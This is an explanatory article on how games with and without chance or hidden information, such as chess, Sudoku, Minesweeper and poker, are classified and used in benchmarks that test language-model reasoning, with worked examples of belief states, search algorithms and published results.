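# Deterministic and stochastic games as tests of language-model reasoning

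## What makes a game deterministic, random or hidden?

Researchers test how well language models reason by having them play games. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) reads the position as text and writes back a move, and other software checks the move against the rules and returns the new position. Chess, Sudoku, mazes, Minesweeper and poker have all been used this way. Their rules are exact and their results are easy to score, so a tester does not have to judge whether an answer was good.

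Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems for comparing models, often separate two kinds of game. *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) calls a game deterministic if the same action in the same state always produces the same next state, as in chess, Sudoku or a maze. It calls a game stochastic if it has randomness or hidden information, as in Minesweeper or poker. Minesweeper is an odd example, because "stochastic" means "random" and nothing random happens after the program scatters the mines at the start. The player just can't see where they are. Randomness and hidden information can each occur without the other.

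### States, actions and transitions

The usual formal model of a one-player game is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition function and reward function.

A state is everything about the game at one moment that, with the rules, determines what can happen next. In chess, it includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether a king has moved, because the legal moves depend on all three. An action is a move. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the player takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate reward for that action. Many games give no reward until the end, then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

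A game is deterministic if, for every state and every legal action, one next state has probability 1. Writing a 7 into an empty Sudoku cell always gives the same grid with a 7 in that cell. Backgammon is not deterministic because, although moving a checker changes the board predictably, the next player then rolls two dice, and the 21 possible rolls lead to 21 different states. A double six has probability 1/36, and a six and a five has probability 1/18.

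An opponent's reply is uncertain too, but it does not count as chance. The reply is another action that the transition function takes as input, so chess is deterministic even when the opponent is hard to predict.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. To compare policies, a player needs the expected value, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. The dice game Pig gives a simple case. A player rolls one die as often as they like and adds up the results, but a 1 wipes out the points from that turn. With 12 points so far, another roll has a 1/6 chance of losing 12 and a 5/6 chance of adding 4 on average, so its expected value is 5/6 × 4 − 1/6 × 12, or about +1.3 points. At 20 points the gain and the loss cancel out. Someone who wants the most points per turn should therefore roll below 20 and stop above it. (Someone who wants to win the game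 should sometimes do otherwise, since the two players' scores matter as well.)

For games of many moves, the calculation runs through the later states. Under a policy π, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum is over all next states s′. Kaelbling and colleagues also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which is unnecessary in a game that is sure to end.

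In a deterministic game the sum has a single term, because each action has only one possible result. A player alone in a maze can therefore work out the whole route before taking a step. Bonet (2009), in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, calls the deterministic case the simplest model of sequential decisions, which standard search algorithms solve by finding a sequence of actions. When a game involves chance, a fixed sequence will rarely go as planned, so the player needs a full policy that gives an action for every situation that could arise.

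### Two properties, four kinds of game

In an MDP, the player always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds hidden information. It is an MDP in which the player receives an observation after each action instead of seeing the state. An observation function gives the probability of each observation for each action and resulting state. When two states can produce the same observation, the player may be unable to tell which state the game is in.

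The extensive-form game, the standard model for several players, separates chance from hidden information even more clearly. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tree of states with payoffs at the ends of the branches and a rule for whose turn it is. Chance is modelled as an extra player, "nature", whose moves follow set probabilities. Hidden information is modelled with information sets. A player's information set at a given state contains all the states that the player cannot tell apart from it. A game has perfect information when every information set contains just one state, and imperfect information otherwise. A game can therefore have imperfect information without any chance moves, or have chance moves whose outcomes every player sees.

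OpenSpiel's *Available games*, the catalogue of a library of games for research, accordingly has one label for chance and another for information. Adding Sudoku, mazes and Mastermind, which the catalogue does not list, gives this table:

| | Nothing hidden | Something hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **No chance** | chess, Sudoku, a maze in full view | Dark Hex, Kriegspiel, Battleship, Mastermind |
| **Chance** | backgammon, 2048, Pig | poker, bridge, blackjack |

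In 2048, a player slides numbered tiles together, and after each move a new tile appears in a random place, where the player can see it. In Hex, two players try to link opposite sides of a board with their tokens. Dark Hex is the same game, except that neither player can see the other's tokens. Kriegspiel is chess with the opponent's pieces hidden. In Mastermind, the player guesses a secret word and learns after each guess how many letters are in the right position and how many are in the word but in the wrong position.

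Sudoku has no hidden information, even though the player does not know the solution, because the whole grid is visible and the solution can be worked out from it. In Mastermind, several words usually fit the answers after the first guess, and the player cannot work out by reasoning alone which one is the secret. Only this kind of ignorance counts as "hidden" in the formal sense. A maze's category depends on how it is presented. Bonet's list of games with hidden information but no chance includes one in which a robot must cross a grid without knowing whether some of the cells are passable.

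Games with simultaneous moves fit the table less well. Soemers and colleagues note that one can always rewrite such a game so that the players take turns, with each move hidden until everyone has chosen. On that reading, simultaneous choice is a small amount of hidden information. OpenSpiel labels these games inconsistently. It lists the Prisoner's Dilemma as "perfect information" but Oshi-Zumo, a simultaneous bidding game, as "imperfect".

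### Belief states

A player who cannot see the state can track what it might be with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with what the player has seen. After each action and observation, the player uses the transition function to compute the probability of each possible next state. The player then multiplies each of these by the probability that the state would produce the actual observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

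Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, where square 3 is the goal and the other squares look alike. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a walker who would leave the corridor stays put. The walker starts with a probability of 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After one attempted step east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The walker is now fairly sure of being in square 4, at the east end, but can never rule out squares 1 and 2, because any step may have gone west.

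That doubt remains because a step east can fail by chance. If every step worked, two steps without seeing the goal would leave square 4 as the only possible position. Bonet proves more generally that when moves and observations are deterministic and only the starting state is uncertain, the number of states the player must consider possible never grows. Each observation permanently rules out the states that don't match it. Only a finite number of belief states can arise, whereas in a general POMDP the number is typically infinite.

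### Minesweeper, click by click

Minesweeper is a game of this kind, and *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, describes its rules. The player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. Each safe square, once uncovered, shows how many of the eight squares around it hold mines. The player knows the total number of mines and wins by uncovering every safe square.

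A strip of five squares, A to E, with two mines is small enough to work through completely. Each square's only neighbours are the ones directly to its left and right. There are ten ways to place the two mines, and if the program chooses among them evenly, each has probability 1/10. Suppose the player opens the middle square, C.

| Result of opening C | Layouts that give it (mined squares) | Probability |
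|---|---|---|
| Mine | AC, BC, CD, CE | 4/10 |
| Shows 0 | AE | 1/10 |
| Shows 1 | AB, AD, BE, DE | 4/10 |
| Shows 2 | BD | 1/10 |

Each layout appears in exactly one row. If the mines are at A and D, opening C always shows a 1, and each of the other nine layouts also fixes the result. The fractions in the last column come only from averaging over the layouts that the player cannot tell apart.

A 0 or a 2 reveals the whole layout, and the player wins. A 1 leaves four equally likely layouts. Opening A then hits a mine in two of them (AB and AD), shows a 1 in BE and shows a 0 in DE, so the player loses with probability 1/2 and otherwise knows the layout. The other three covered squares are just as risky, so no choice can do better than 1/2. Opening C therefore gives a 1/10 + 1/10 + 4/10 × 1/2, or 40 per cent, chance of winning.

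This calculation replaces the original game with one whose states are belief states. A click leads from one belief state to several possible others, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues call this new game the belief MDP. The probability of moving from belief b to belief b′ after action a is the total probability of the observations that would change b into b′. The reward is the average of the original rewards, weighted by b. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, together with correct updating, is also optimal for the original game. So a deterministic game with hidden information becomes a random game with none, since players always know their own beliefs.

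In the belief MDP, a move's value depends partly on what it reveals. Suppose the player had opened B first and seen a 1. One mine is then at A or C, and the other is at D or E. A and C are equally risky, each with a 1/2 chance of holding a mine. But if C is safe, its number shows whether D holds a mine, and the player wins. If A is safe, its number only repeats what the player already knows about B, and the player still has to make a 50-50 guess between D and E. Opening C therefore wins half the time, while opening A wins a quarter of the time.

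Real boards have far too many layouts to list this way. A beginner's board of 81 squares and 10 mines has about 1.9 trillion. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*, show how a program can track the possibilities in pieces, and they use Minesweeper as one of their tests. The program tracks only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. It can therefore find a square that is safe in every remaining layout, but it can't choose between two risky ones.

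Minesweeper can be modelled as either fully or partially observable, and papers differ in which label they use. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Minesweeper* (2020) treats it as partially observable, with a belief state that covers every arrangement of mines compatible with the board. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) calls the ordinary game an MDP and reserves "POMDP" for a version in which the player sees only the square under the cursor. *Fast constraint satisfaction problem and learning-based algorithm for solving Minesweeper* (2021) sets out both formulations and notes that the opened squares are a part of the state that is always visible. Both labels are valid because they rest on different definitions of the state. If the state is the visible board, nothing is hidden and clicks have random results, whereas if it includes the mines, much is hidden and clicks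 have fixed results. The visible board can stand in for the belief state because it determines which layouts are still possible, and all of them are equally likely.

Minesweeper's mines are placed at random. Soemers and colleagues point out that a game with several possible starting positions is equivalent to one that opens with a single chance move. OpenSpiel appears to treat the deal in card games as a chance move, since it labels solitaire "non-deterministic" even though the shuffle is the only random part. Under that convention, Minesweeper would be in the same category as poker, but it belongs with Mastermind if the game is taken to start after the mines are placed.

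The same freedom exists for poker, where the shuffle fixes the order of the deck before anyone bets. It also exists for backgammon, since a referee could roll all the dice in advance and seal the results in an envelope, and the players would face the same decisions. The games differ in how much anyone can find out before it matters. In backgammon, no move gives a clue to the next roll. In Minesweeper, a player can learn about the mines by opening safe squares near them. In poker, another player already knows part of what is hidden and acts on it. The most accurate short description of Minesweeper is probably "hidden information with a random start."

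### Perfect and complete information

Complete and incomplete information are easy to confuse with perfect and imperfect information. Harsanyi (1967) distinguishes them in a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Players have complete information if they know the rules of the game, including each player's available strategies and payoffs for each outcome, and perfect information if they know all the earlier moves made by the players and by chance. Poker has complete but imperfect information because the players know the hand rankings, betting rules and payoffs, but not each other's cards.

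Harsanyi's example of incomplete information is a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs. Neither can tell what profit the other would make from a given pair of prices, so they do not fully know what game they are playing. Reasoning about this directly leads to an infinite regress, because each firm must guess the other's costs, then the other's guess about its own costs, and so on. Harsanyi solved this by imagining a lottery before the game that sets both firms' costs. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own result. They now play a game of complete but imperfect information, like a card game in which each player sees only their own card.

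Partly because this conversion is so routine, authors often use the two terms interchangeably. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that classifies chance and information separately, puts Kuhn poker under "incomplete information". Both players in Kuhn poker know the three-card deck, the bets and the payoffs, so in Harsanyi's terms its information is complete, though imperfect. A sealed-bid auction is a better example of incomplete information, since a bidder does not know what the item is worth to the others. The slip matters little for most purposes, but the two kinds of game differ in practice in where the probabilities come from. A poker player can count them from the deck, while a firm has to form its own estimate of a rival's costs, and the rival may well have a different one.

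### Shapley's stochastic games

The term "stochastic game" also had an exact meaning long before benchmark authors used it. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At each stage, the players choose their actions simultaneously. The current state and the chosen actions determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. In Shapley's version, play eventually ends with probability 1. Later authors extended the theory to games that never end.

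In a stochastic game, each player observes the current state before choosing, as Mertens and Neyman (1982) specify in *Stochastic games have a value*. Shapley's term therefore covers games with chance in which the only hidden information is the other player's simultaneous choice. It also includes games without chance, where every transition probability is 0 or 1. Poker falls outside the definition because it has hidden cards, although it is a standard example of a stochastic game in the benchmark literature. Minesweeper also falls outside it if the mines are part of the state, but the belief MDP of Minesweeper is a single-player stochastic game in Shapley's sense.

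## Why do benchmarks separate the two kinds, and where do they draw the line?

The formal definitions allow four kinds of game, but benchmark designers often use only two, because they care more about which abilities a game tests than about how it works. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues give the usual argument. They first separate puzzles with formal rules, such as chess and Minesweeper, from riddles and commonsense questions, which depend on knowledge of the world. They then divide the rule-based puzzles into deterministic and stochastic ones. In a deterministic game, a player can rely entirely on deduction (working out what must be true) and forward search (following possible moves to their results). A stochastic game also requires the player to infer probabilities, weigh risks and reason from incomplete information.

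If this is right, a model could be good at the first kind of game and bad at the second, and an average over both would hide the difference.

Their stochastic class is broad. It includes social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which players talk, lie and try to work out who belongs to a secret team. It even includes logic questions with missing facts, where the model picks an answer instead of making moves.

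Benchmarks also keep the two kinds apart for practical reasons. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses only deterministic games with perfect information, partly because a program can compute the exact best play if the game is small enough, which lets the tester mark each move right or wrong. *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves stochastic puzzles out of the tests in which models play move by move, because chance makes the scores vary so much that a reliable result would take too many games.

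This may help explain why, as Giadikiaroglou and colleagues noted in 2024, research at the time focused mostly on deterministic puzzles. For example, they found that researchers had applied Tree-of-Thought, a method in which a model explores several branches of reasoning, only to deterministic puzzles. They called the uncertainty in stochastic puzzles a promising direction for future work.

### Four later designs

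GTBench, the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, labels its ten games by whether information is complete, whether chance is involved, and whether players move simultaneously or in turn. The dice game Pig has complete information but involves chance. Kuhn poker has incomplete information and involves chance because the deal is random. None of the ten games has hidden information without chance. In their analysis, Duan and colleagues return to two groups: the four games with neither chance nor hidden information, such as Connect Four, and the remaining six. They justify the second group by saying that all its games involve randomness, but it includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only uncertainty is what the other player will do.

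PuzzlePlex, by Long and colleagues, has 15 puzzles and divides them by chance and by number of players:

| | One player | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | 3 | 7 |
| **Stochastic** | 3 | 2 |

Long and colleagues call a game stochastic if repeating the same operation in the same state can give different results. That definition fits a puzzle in which the player draws random coins from a bag. In Ruby Risks, the player asks for a number of rubies from each closed box in turn and gets nothing if the box holds fewer. The contents are fixed before the first request, so Ruby Risks, like Minesweeper, fits the definition only if "state" means what the player can see.

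*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its games and opponents from Botzone, an online platform to which people submit game-playing programs. It uses five deterministic games with perfect information (tic-tac-toe, Gomoku, Ataxx, Reversi and chess) and three stochastic games with imperfect information (Texas Hold'em, Fight the Landlord and Mahjong). Models play against programs of fixed strength instead of against each other, so a model's rating does not change when other models join the benchmark. The level 0 program moves at random, and each higher level typically wins 70 to 90 per cent of its games against the level below. A model moves up when it wins at least half its games at its current level. A level in chess cannot be compared with a level in Mahjong.

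Chance and hidden information always occur together in BotzoneBench, so if a model does worse at the card games, either could be the reason. The number of players could also explain it, since Fight the Landlord and Mahjong have more than two.

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the competition platform Kaggle, began with chess and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that chess gives players perfect information, which people rarely have when making real decisions. Poker would test how models quantify uncertainty and manage risk. Werewolf would test communication and negotiation, and let researchers study, without real-world harm, how well models deceive and detect deception. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues put poker and Werewolf in the same class, but Kelly gave different reasons for adding each.

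Resemblance to real life is a reason to add games with hidden information, but poker decisions are still better defined than most real ones because players can calculate the probabilities from the deck.

By November 2026, Game Arena's main ranking covered ten games, excluding Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes these games by their rules and by what they demand of a player. Its table of rules shows whether each game has perfect information, whether anyone has solved it, how many players it has, whether moving first helps, and whether one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper names randomness as another relevant property, but the table has no column for it. To measure the demands, fifteen researchers who did not write the paper rated the games they knew from 0 to 5 on six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty,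 reasoning about other players, and language.

### Has the imbalance changed?

Long and colleagues compared PuzzlePlex with nine earlier puzzle benchmarks. All nine included deterministic puzzles, but only three included stochastic ones. *Age of LLM* (2026), which tests models in a war game where each side sees only part of the map, criticizes GTBench and similar benchmarks for mostly using games with no hidden information. This is only narrowly true of GTBench, where four of the ten games have hidden information.

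Newer work is more balanced. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 360 games generated from rules on Wikipedia. Of these, 46.1 per cent have imperfect information, 36.9 per cent have perfect information and no random events, and 16.9 per cent have perfect information and random events. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) directly tests whether models can infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a version of Kuhn poker. Half of Game Arena's ten games have imperfect information.

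Benchmarks now cover hidden information, but few include games where chance matters but nothing is hidden, such as backgammon. BotzoneBench and Game Arena have none, and GTBench has only Pig. All five stochastic puzzles in PuzzlePlex hide something from the player, even if it is only the opponent's simultaneous choice. Results on these benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how models handle chance alone.

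### Three games under five schemes

Minesweeper, Dark Hex and Mastermind all have hidden information but no randomness once play has begun. The table shows where each game would fall in each scheme. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues classify Minesweeper, and Plomecka and colleagues classify Dark Hex. The other entries are inferences from each scheme's definitions or its treatment of similar games.

| Scheme | Minesweeper | Dark Hex | Mastermind |
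|---|---|---|---|
| Survey by Giadikiaroglou and colleagues | stochastic | stochastic | stochastic |
| GTBench | incomplete information, probabilistic | incomplete information, deterministic | incomplete information; probabilistic if the word is drawn at random |
| PuzzlePlex | one-player stochastic | two-player stochastic | one-player stochastic |
| BotzoneBench | stochastic, imperfect information | no category | stochastic, imperfect information, if the word is drawn at random |
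| Game Arena | imperfect information | imperfect information | imperfect information |

The GTBench entry for Minesweeper treats the placement of the mines like the deal in Kuhn poker. Mastermind's classification in GTBench and BotzoneBench depends on whether a program draws the secret word or a person chooses it, although the player's task is much the same either way. The closest precedent for Mastermind in PuzzlePlex is ExclusivityProbes, in which the player looks for hidden particles by asking whether a given point contains one. Long and colleagues describe it as a "deductive search game" but label it stochastic.

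Dark Hex's classification changes the most between schemes. The survey's scheme would group it with poker, while GTBench's chance axis would group it with chess, and OpenSpiel also labels it deterministic. If a model played chess well and Dark Hex poorly, a tester using the survey's scheme would count this as a weakness in stochastic games, even though Dark Hex has no dice or cards and the model may have had trouble tracking where the opponent's tokens could be.

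Other papers draw the line elsewhere. *ProxyWar* (2026) labels 2048 "Perfect+Random" and mazes as both perfect and partial information. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reverses the survey's grouping by treating randomness as one source of imperfect information, so the next roll of a die counts as something the player cannot see.

### Hidden information without guessing

Some games with hidden information need no probabilities. Take a Minesweeper strip of four squares, A to D, with one mine, and suppose the program guarantees that A is safe. If A shows a 1, the mine is at B. If A shows a 0, B is safe, and B shows a 1 if the mine is at C or a 0 if it is at D. The player can always win by deduction. Without the guarantee, the first click hits the mine a quarter of the time, however well the player reasons.

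ExclusivityProbes can be just as simple. If two particles are hidden at opposite corners of a square, they must lie on one of the two diagonals, and the player can find out which by asking about any corner. In Mastermind, a guess that fits all the earlier answers is either correct or rules out at least itself, so a careful player with enough guesses always finds the word. Probabilities become useful when the player wants to minimize the average number of guesses.

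*S3Gym* (2026) lists Minesweeper under "State Inference and Deduction", next to a task in which the model uses a sequence of board positions to work out how pieces move.

These puzzles still differ from Sudoku because the player has to keep track of several possible states and choose what to find out next, which is a form of reasoning from incomplete information. But the player doesn't have to weigh risks or estimate probabilities. Giadikiaroglou and colleagues list these three demands together, but a game can have one without the others.

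### Deterministic games too large to search

Chess also involves judgement under uncertainty, even though its rules leave nothing to chance, because it has too many positions to examine them all. Li and colleagues put the number of possible states at about 10⁴ for tic-tac-toe and 10⁴³ for chess. A program that examined ten million chess positions a second would need about 3 × 10²⁸ years to get through them. Players instead look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Kelly says that language models rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves worth considering, rather than on brute-force calculation as chess engines do.

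Size alone does not determine which games require this. Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁷ states, yet the version without special opening rules has a known winning strategy. According to Plomecka and colleagues, checkers and Four in a Row are solved but chess is not, and researchers have essentially solved two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, despite its hidden cards and random deal. Even when a game has been solved, a language model may not be able to find the solution during play.

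A chess player is unsure because there is too little time to calculate. More calculation would eventually settle the matter in chess, but no amount of it would tell a poker player the next card. This difference also affects scoring, because a strong chess engine can usually identify a mistake, while a poker player who loses a hand may have made the right decision.

### Typical demands

One defense of the two classes is that they describe what games typically demand. Most poker hands require weighing probabilities and most Sudoku grids do not, so the classes can be useful even if some games are exceptions.

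The ratings that Plomecka and colleagues collected partly support this. The five board games with perfect information scored between 0.20 and 1.00 for reasoning about uncertainty, and the other five games scored between 3.11 and 4.93. No game fell in between. Planning does not divide the games so neatly, since Dark Hex scored 4.25 and Dots and Boxes, which is fully visible, scored 4.00. The average ratings for chess, Dark Hex and poker were:

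| | Planning | Tactics | Spatial | Uncertainty | Other players | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Dark Hex | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |

Poker was rated as requiring less planning than any of the five fully visible games, so it differs from chess in more than uncertainty. A model that does better at chess than at poker may just be better at planning. Dark Hex looks more like chess with uncertainty added. If the six ratings are treated as coordinates, it is 3.2 from chess and 4.3 from poker. Only four researchers rated it, though, and they often disagreed.

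The scale itself also explains part of the wide gap in the uncertainty ratings. The instructions defined 0 as a game in which "both players observe everything", so raters who followed them had to give chess a 0. The scale was also meant to cover random outcomes and expected value, so backgammon would be hard to rate, because both players see everything but still have to account for the dice.

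## What do Sudoku, mazes and chess reveal about deduction and search?

In Sudoku, mazes and chess, the player sees the whole state and nothing happens by chance. Given enough time, a computer program can solve any of them with decades-old methods. A language model that plays by reasoning has to do something similar in writing, and these methods show where it can go wrong.

### Constraint propagation and backtracking

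In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, every column and every 2×2 corner box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. This one has four clues:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | | | |
| **2** | | | | 4 |
| **3** | | | 2 | |
| **4** | | 3 | | |

Constraint propagation uses each known number to rule out numbers elsewhere. C1 cannot be 1, 2 or 4, because its row has a 1, its column has a 2 and its box has a 4. So C1 is 3. Row 1 now has a 1 and a 3, and column D has a 4, so D1 is 2. That leaves 4 for B1. Repeating this step fills the whole grid without guessing.

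In harder Sudoku puzzles, a solver can reach a point where every empty square has at least two possible numbers. It then needs backtracking. It guesses a number and carries on. If a square later has no possible number, it returns to its latest guess and tries another.

Backtracking also works without propagation. Suppose a program fills the same grid from left to right, always trying the lowest number that breaks no rule. It puts 2 in B1 and 3 in C1. Only 4 is left for D1, but column D already has one. No other number fits in C1, so the program goes back to B1 and replaces the 2 with a 4.

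Propagation is pure deduction, since each number it fills in is certain, while backtracking is search. Most Sudoku programs combine the two because each deduction saves many guesses.

### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search finds the shortest route through a maze. In this one, a player moves up, down, left or right from A1 to C3:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | | | |
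| **2** | | wall | wall | |
| **3** | | | goal | |

The program lists the squares one step from the start, B1 and A2. It then lists the new squares one step from those, C1 and A3, followed by D1 and B3, and finally D2 and C3. C3 is the goal, and it was not among the squares within three steps, all of which the program had already listed, so the shortest route takes four steps.

The program also records how it reached each square, so it can trace the route backwards from C3 through B3, A3 and A2 to A1. It lists the squares it has already visited so that it doesn't go around in circles. A program that followed one path to its end before trying another might have moved right first and found the six-step route through D1.

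### Minimax

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every other move. Minimax assumes the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the player.

Suppose White can capture a pawn with the queen or make a quiet move. A pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9. If White captures the pawn, Black can take the queen, which leaves White 8 points down, or overlook it, which leaves White 1 point up. After the quiet move, Black can keep the material level or lose a pawn. White should choose the move with the better worst case:

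max(min(−8, +1), min(0, +1)) = max(−8, 0) = 0

So White makes the quiet move. If White had overlooked the reply that takes the queen, the capture would have seemed worth +1.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means examining about 900 positions, and looking four moves ahead means about 810,000. Programs can skip many of these without changing the result by using alpha–beta pruning. For example, once White knows that the quiet move guarantees 0, White can reject the capture after finding a single reply worth −8.

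### Doing it in writing

A program stores the position in memory and can restore an earlier one exactly. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time and usually cannot erase anything. To search in writing, it has to work out the new position after each imagined move, consider only legal moves, and return to the right earlier position when a line of moves fails.

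Backtracking from a wrong guess is awkward for a language model because the failed reasoning stays in the text, and the model has to ignore everything it concluded from that guess. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), who studied how models reason about logic puzzles, built this requirement into their analysis software. It counts a conclusion reached under an assumption only within that branch, and only the finding that the assumption was wrong can be used outside the branch.

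Language models can have trouble keeping track of even the current position. The software developer Willison (2024) described experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played chess from a list of moves. The model played much better after seeing three examples, and also when it repeated all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Repeating the moves probably helped it reconstruct the board.

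A model computes internally before producing each token, so a short answer can involve some search that doesn't appear in the text.

### Tracking the state

A model can search reliably only if it knows what each move does. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested this knowledge separately from playing strength. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language, in which a state is a list of facts such as "the pawn is on e4". A program that follows the same rules supplied the correct answers.

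The strongest model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The table shows how often its answer was exactly right:

| Task | All 35 games | Chess | Checkers | Maze game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 15% | 80% | 100% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final state | 65.3% | 10% | 85% | 95% |

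If the model's errors on successive moves were independent, a success rate of 95.6 per cent per move would give about 80 per cent after five moves. The actual figure was somewhat lower. The five-move task also required the model to work out the starting position from the rules, which made it harder.

The 15 per cent for legal chess moves looks worse than it is, because one missing or extra move makes the whole list wrong. Świechowski and colleagues also measured the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, dividing the number of moves in both by the number in either. If a position has 30 legal moves and a model lists 27 of them plus 3 illegal ones, the overlap is 27/33, or 82 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 78 per cent in chess. Such a list is often sufficient for choosing a move, since a player needs only one good legal move, but in a minimax search, missing just one of the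 opponent's replies can lose a queen.

All four models did better in games where moves add facts but never remove them. Moves in tic-tac-toe and Sudoku work this way. In chess, every move also empties a square, and a model that doesn't remove the piece from its old square ends up with the same piece in two places. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best predictor of failure was how deeply the rules for the next state were nested, with one rule depending on another. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was the number of rules for the next state.

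Formatting also caused some failures. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro often had all the facts right but put the brackets in the wrong places, so the checking program could not read its answer. It scored 30 per cent on the game's five-move task, while the weaker Flash model scored 100 per cent.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. As Berdoz and colleagues summarize the findings, accuracy collapsed beyond a certain level of difficulty. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder.

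In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest of n disks, the player must first move the other n − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

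Lawsen objected in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the models had no room to write out such long answers. At about ten tokens per move, fifteen disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models could write, which supports the objection for the largest puzzles. But the models were already failing at eight to ten disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,500 to 10,000 tokens. The limit cannot directly explain those failures, although a model might still cut a long list short.

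Lawsen also objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a client and an agent cross in a small boat, and no client may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. The Apple researchers included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures, so those results should be disregarded.

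Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the answer a few moves at a time. When the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. So Lawsen was right about the river crossing but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

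The Tower of Hanoi requires hardly any search, because a short rule gives every move. It tests whether a model can follow a long procedure without error. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle with eight disks 77 per cent of the time, with ten disks 36 per cent of the time, and with fifteen disks almost never. A small, constant error rate can therefore make the success rate collapse as disks are added, even if the model reasons no worse on large puzzles than on small ones.

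A constant error rate does not explain one of the Apple results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the larger river crossings in training.

### Twenty-one logic puzzles

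The June 2026 study by Berdoz and colleagues avoids the main faults of the Apple tests. They used 21 kinds of grid puzzle from a collection by the programmer Simon Tatham. The researchers had a correct solution to each puzzle, and the answer was one completed grid instead of thousands of moves. Each model tried five puzzles of each kind at each of four levels, without running any code. The percentages solved were:

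| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

The averages hide large differences between types of puzzle. The next table shows how many of five puzzles of each type GPT-5 solved, and the grid size. In Tents, the player puts a tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch. In Towers, the player fills a grid with towers of different heights, using clues about how many are visible from each edge. In Net, the player rotates tiles to connect a network.

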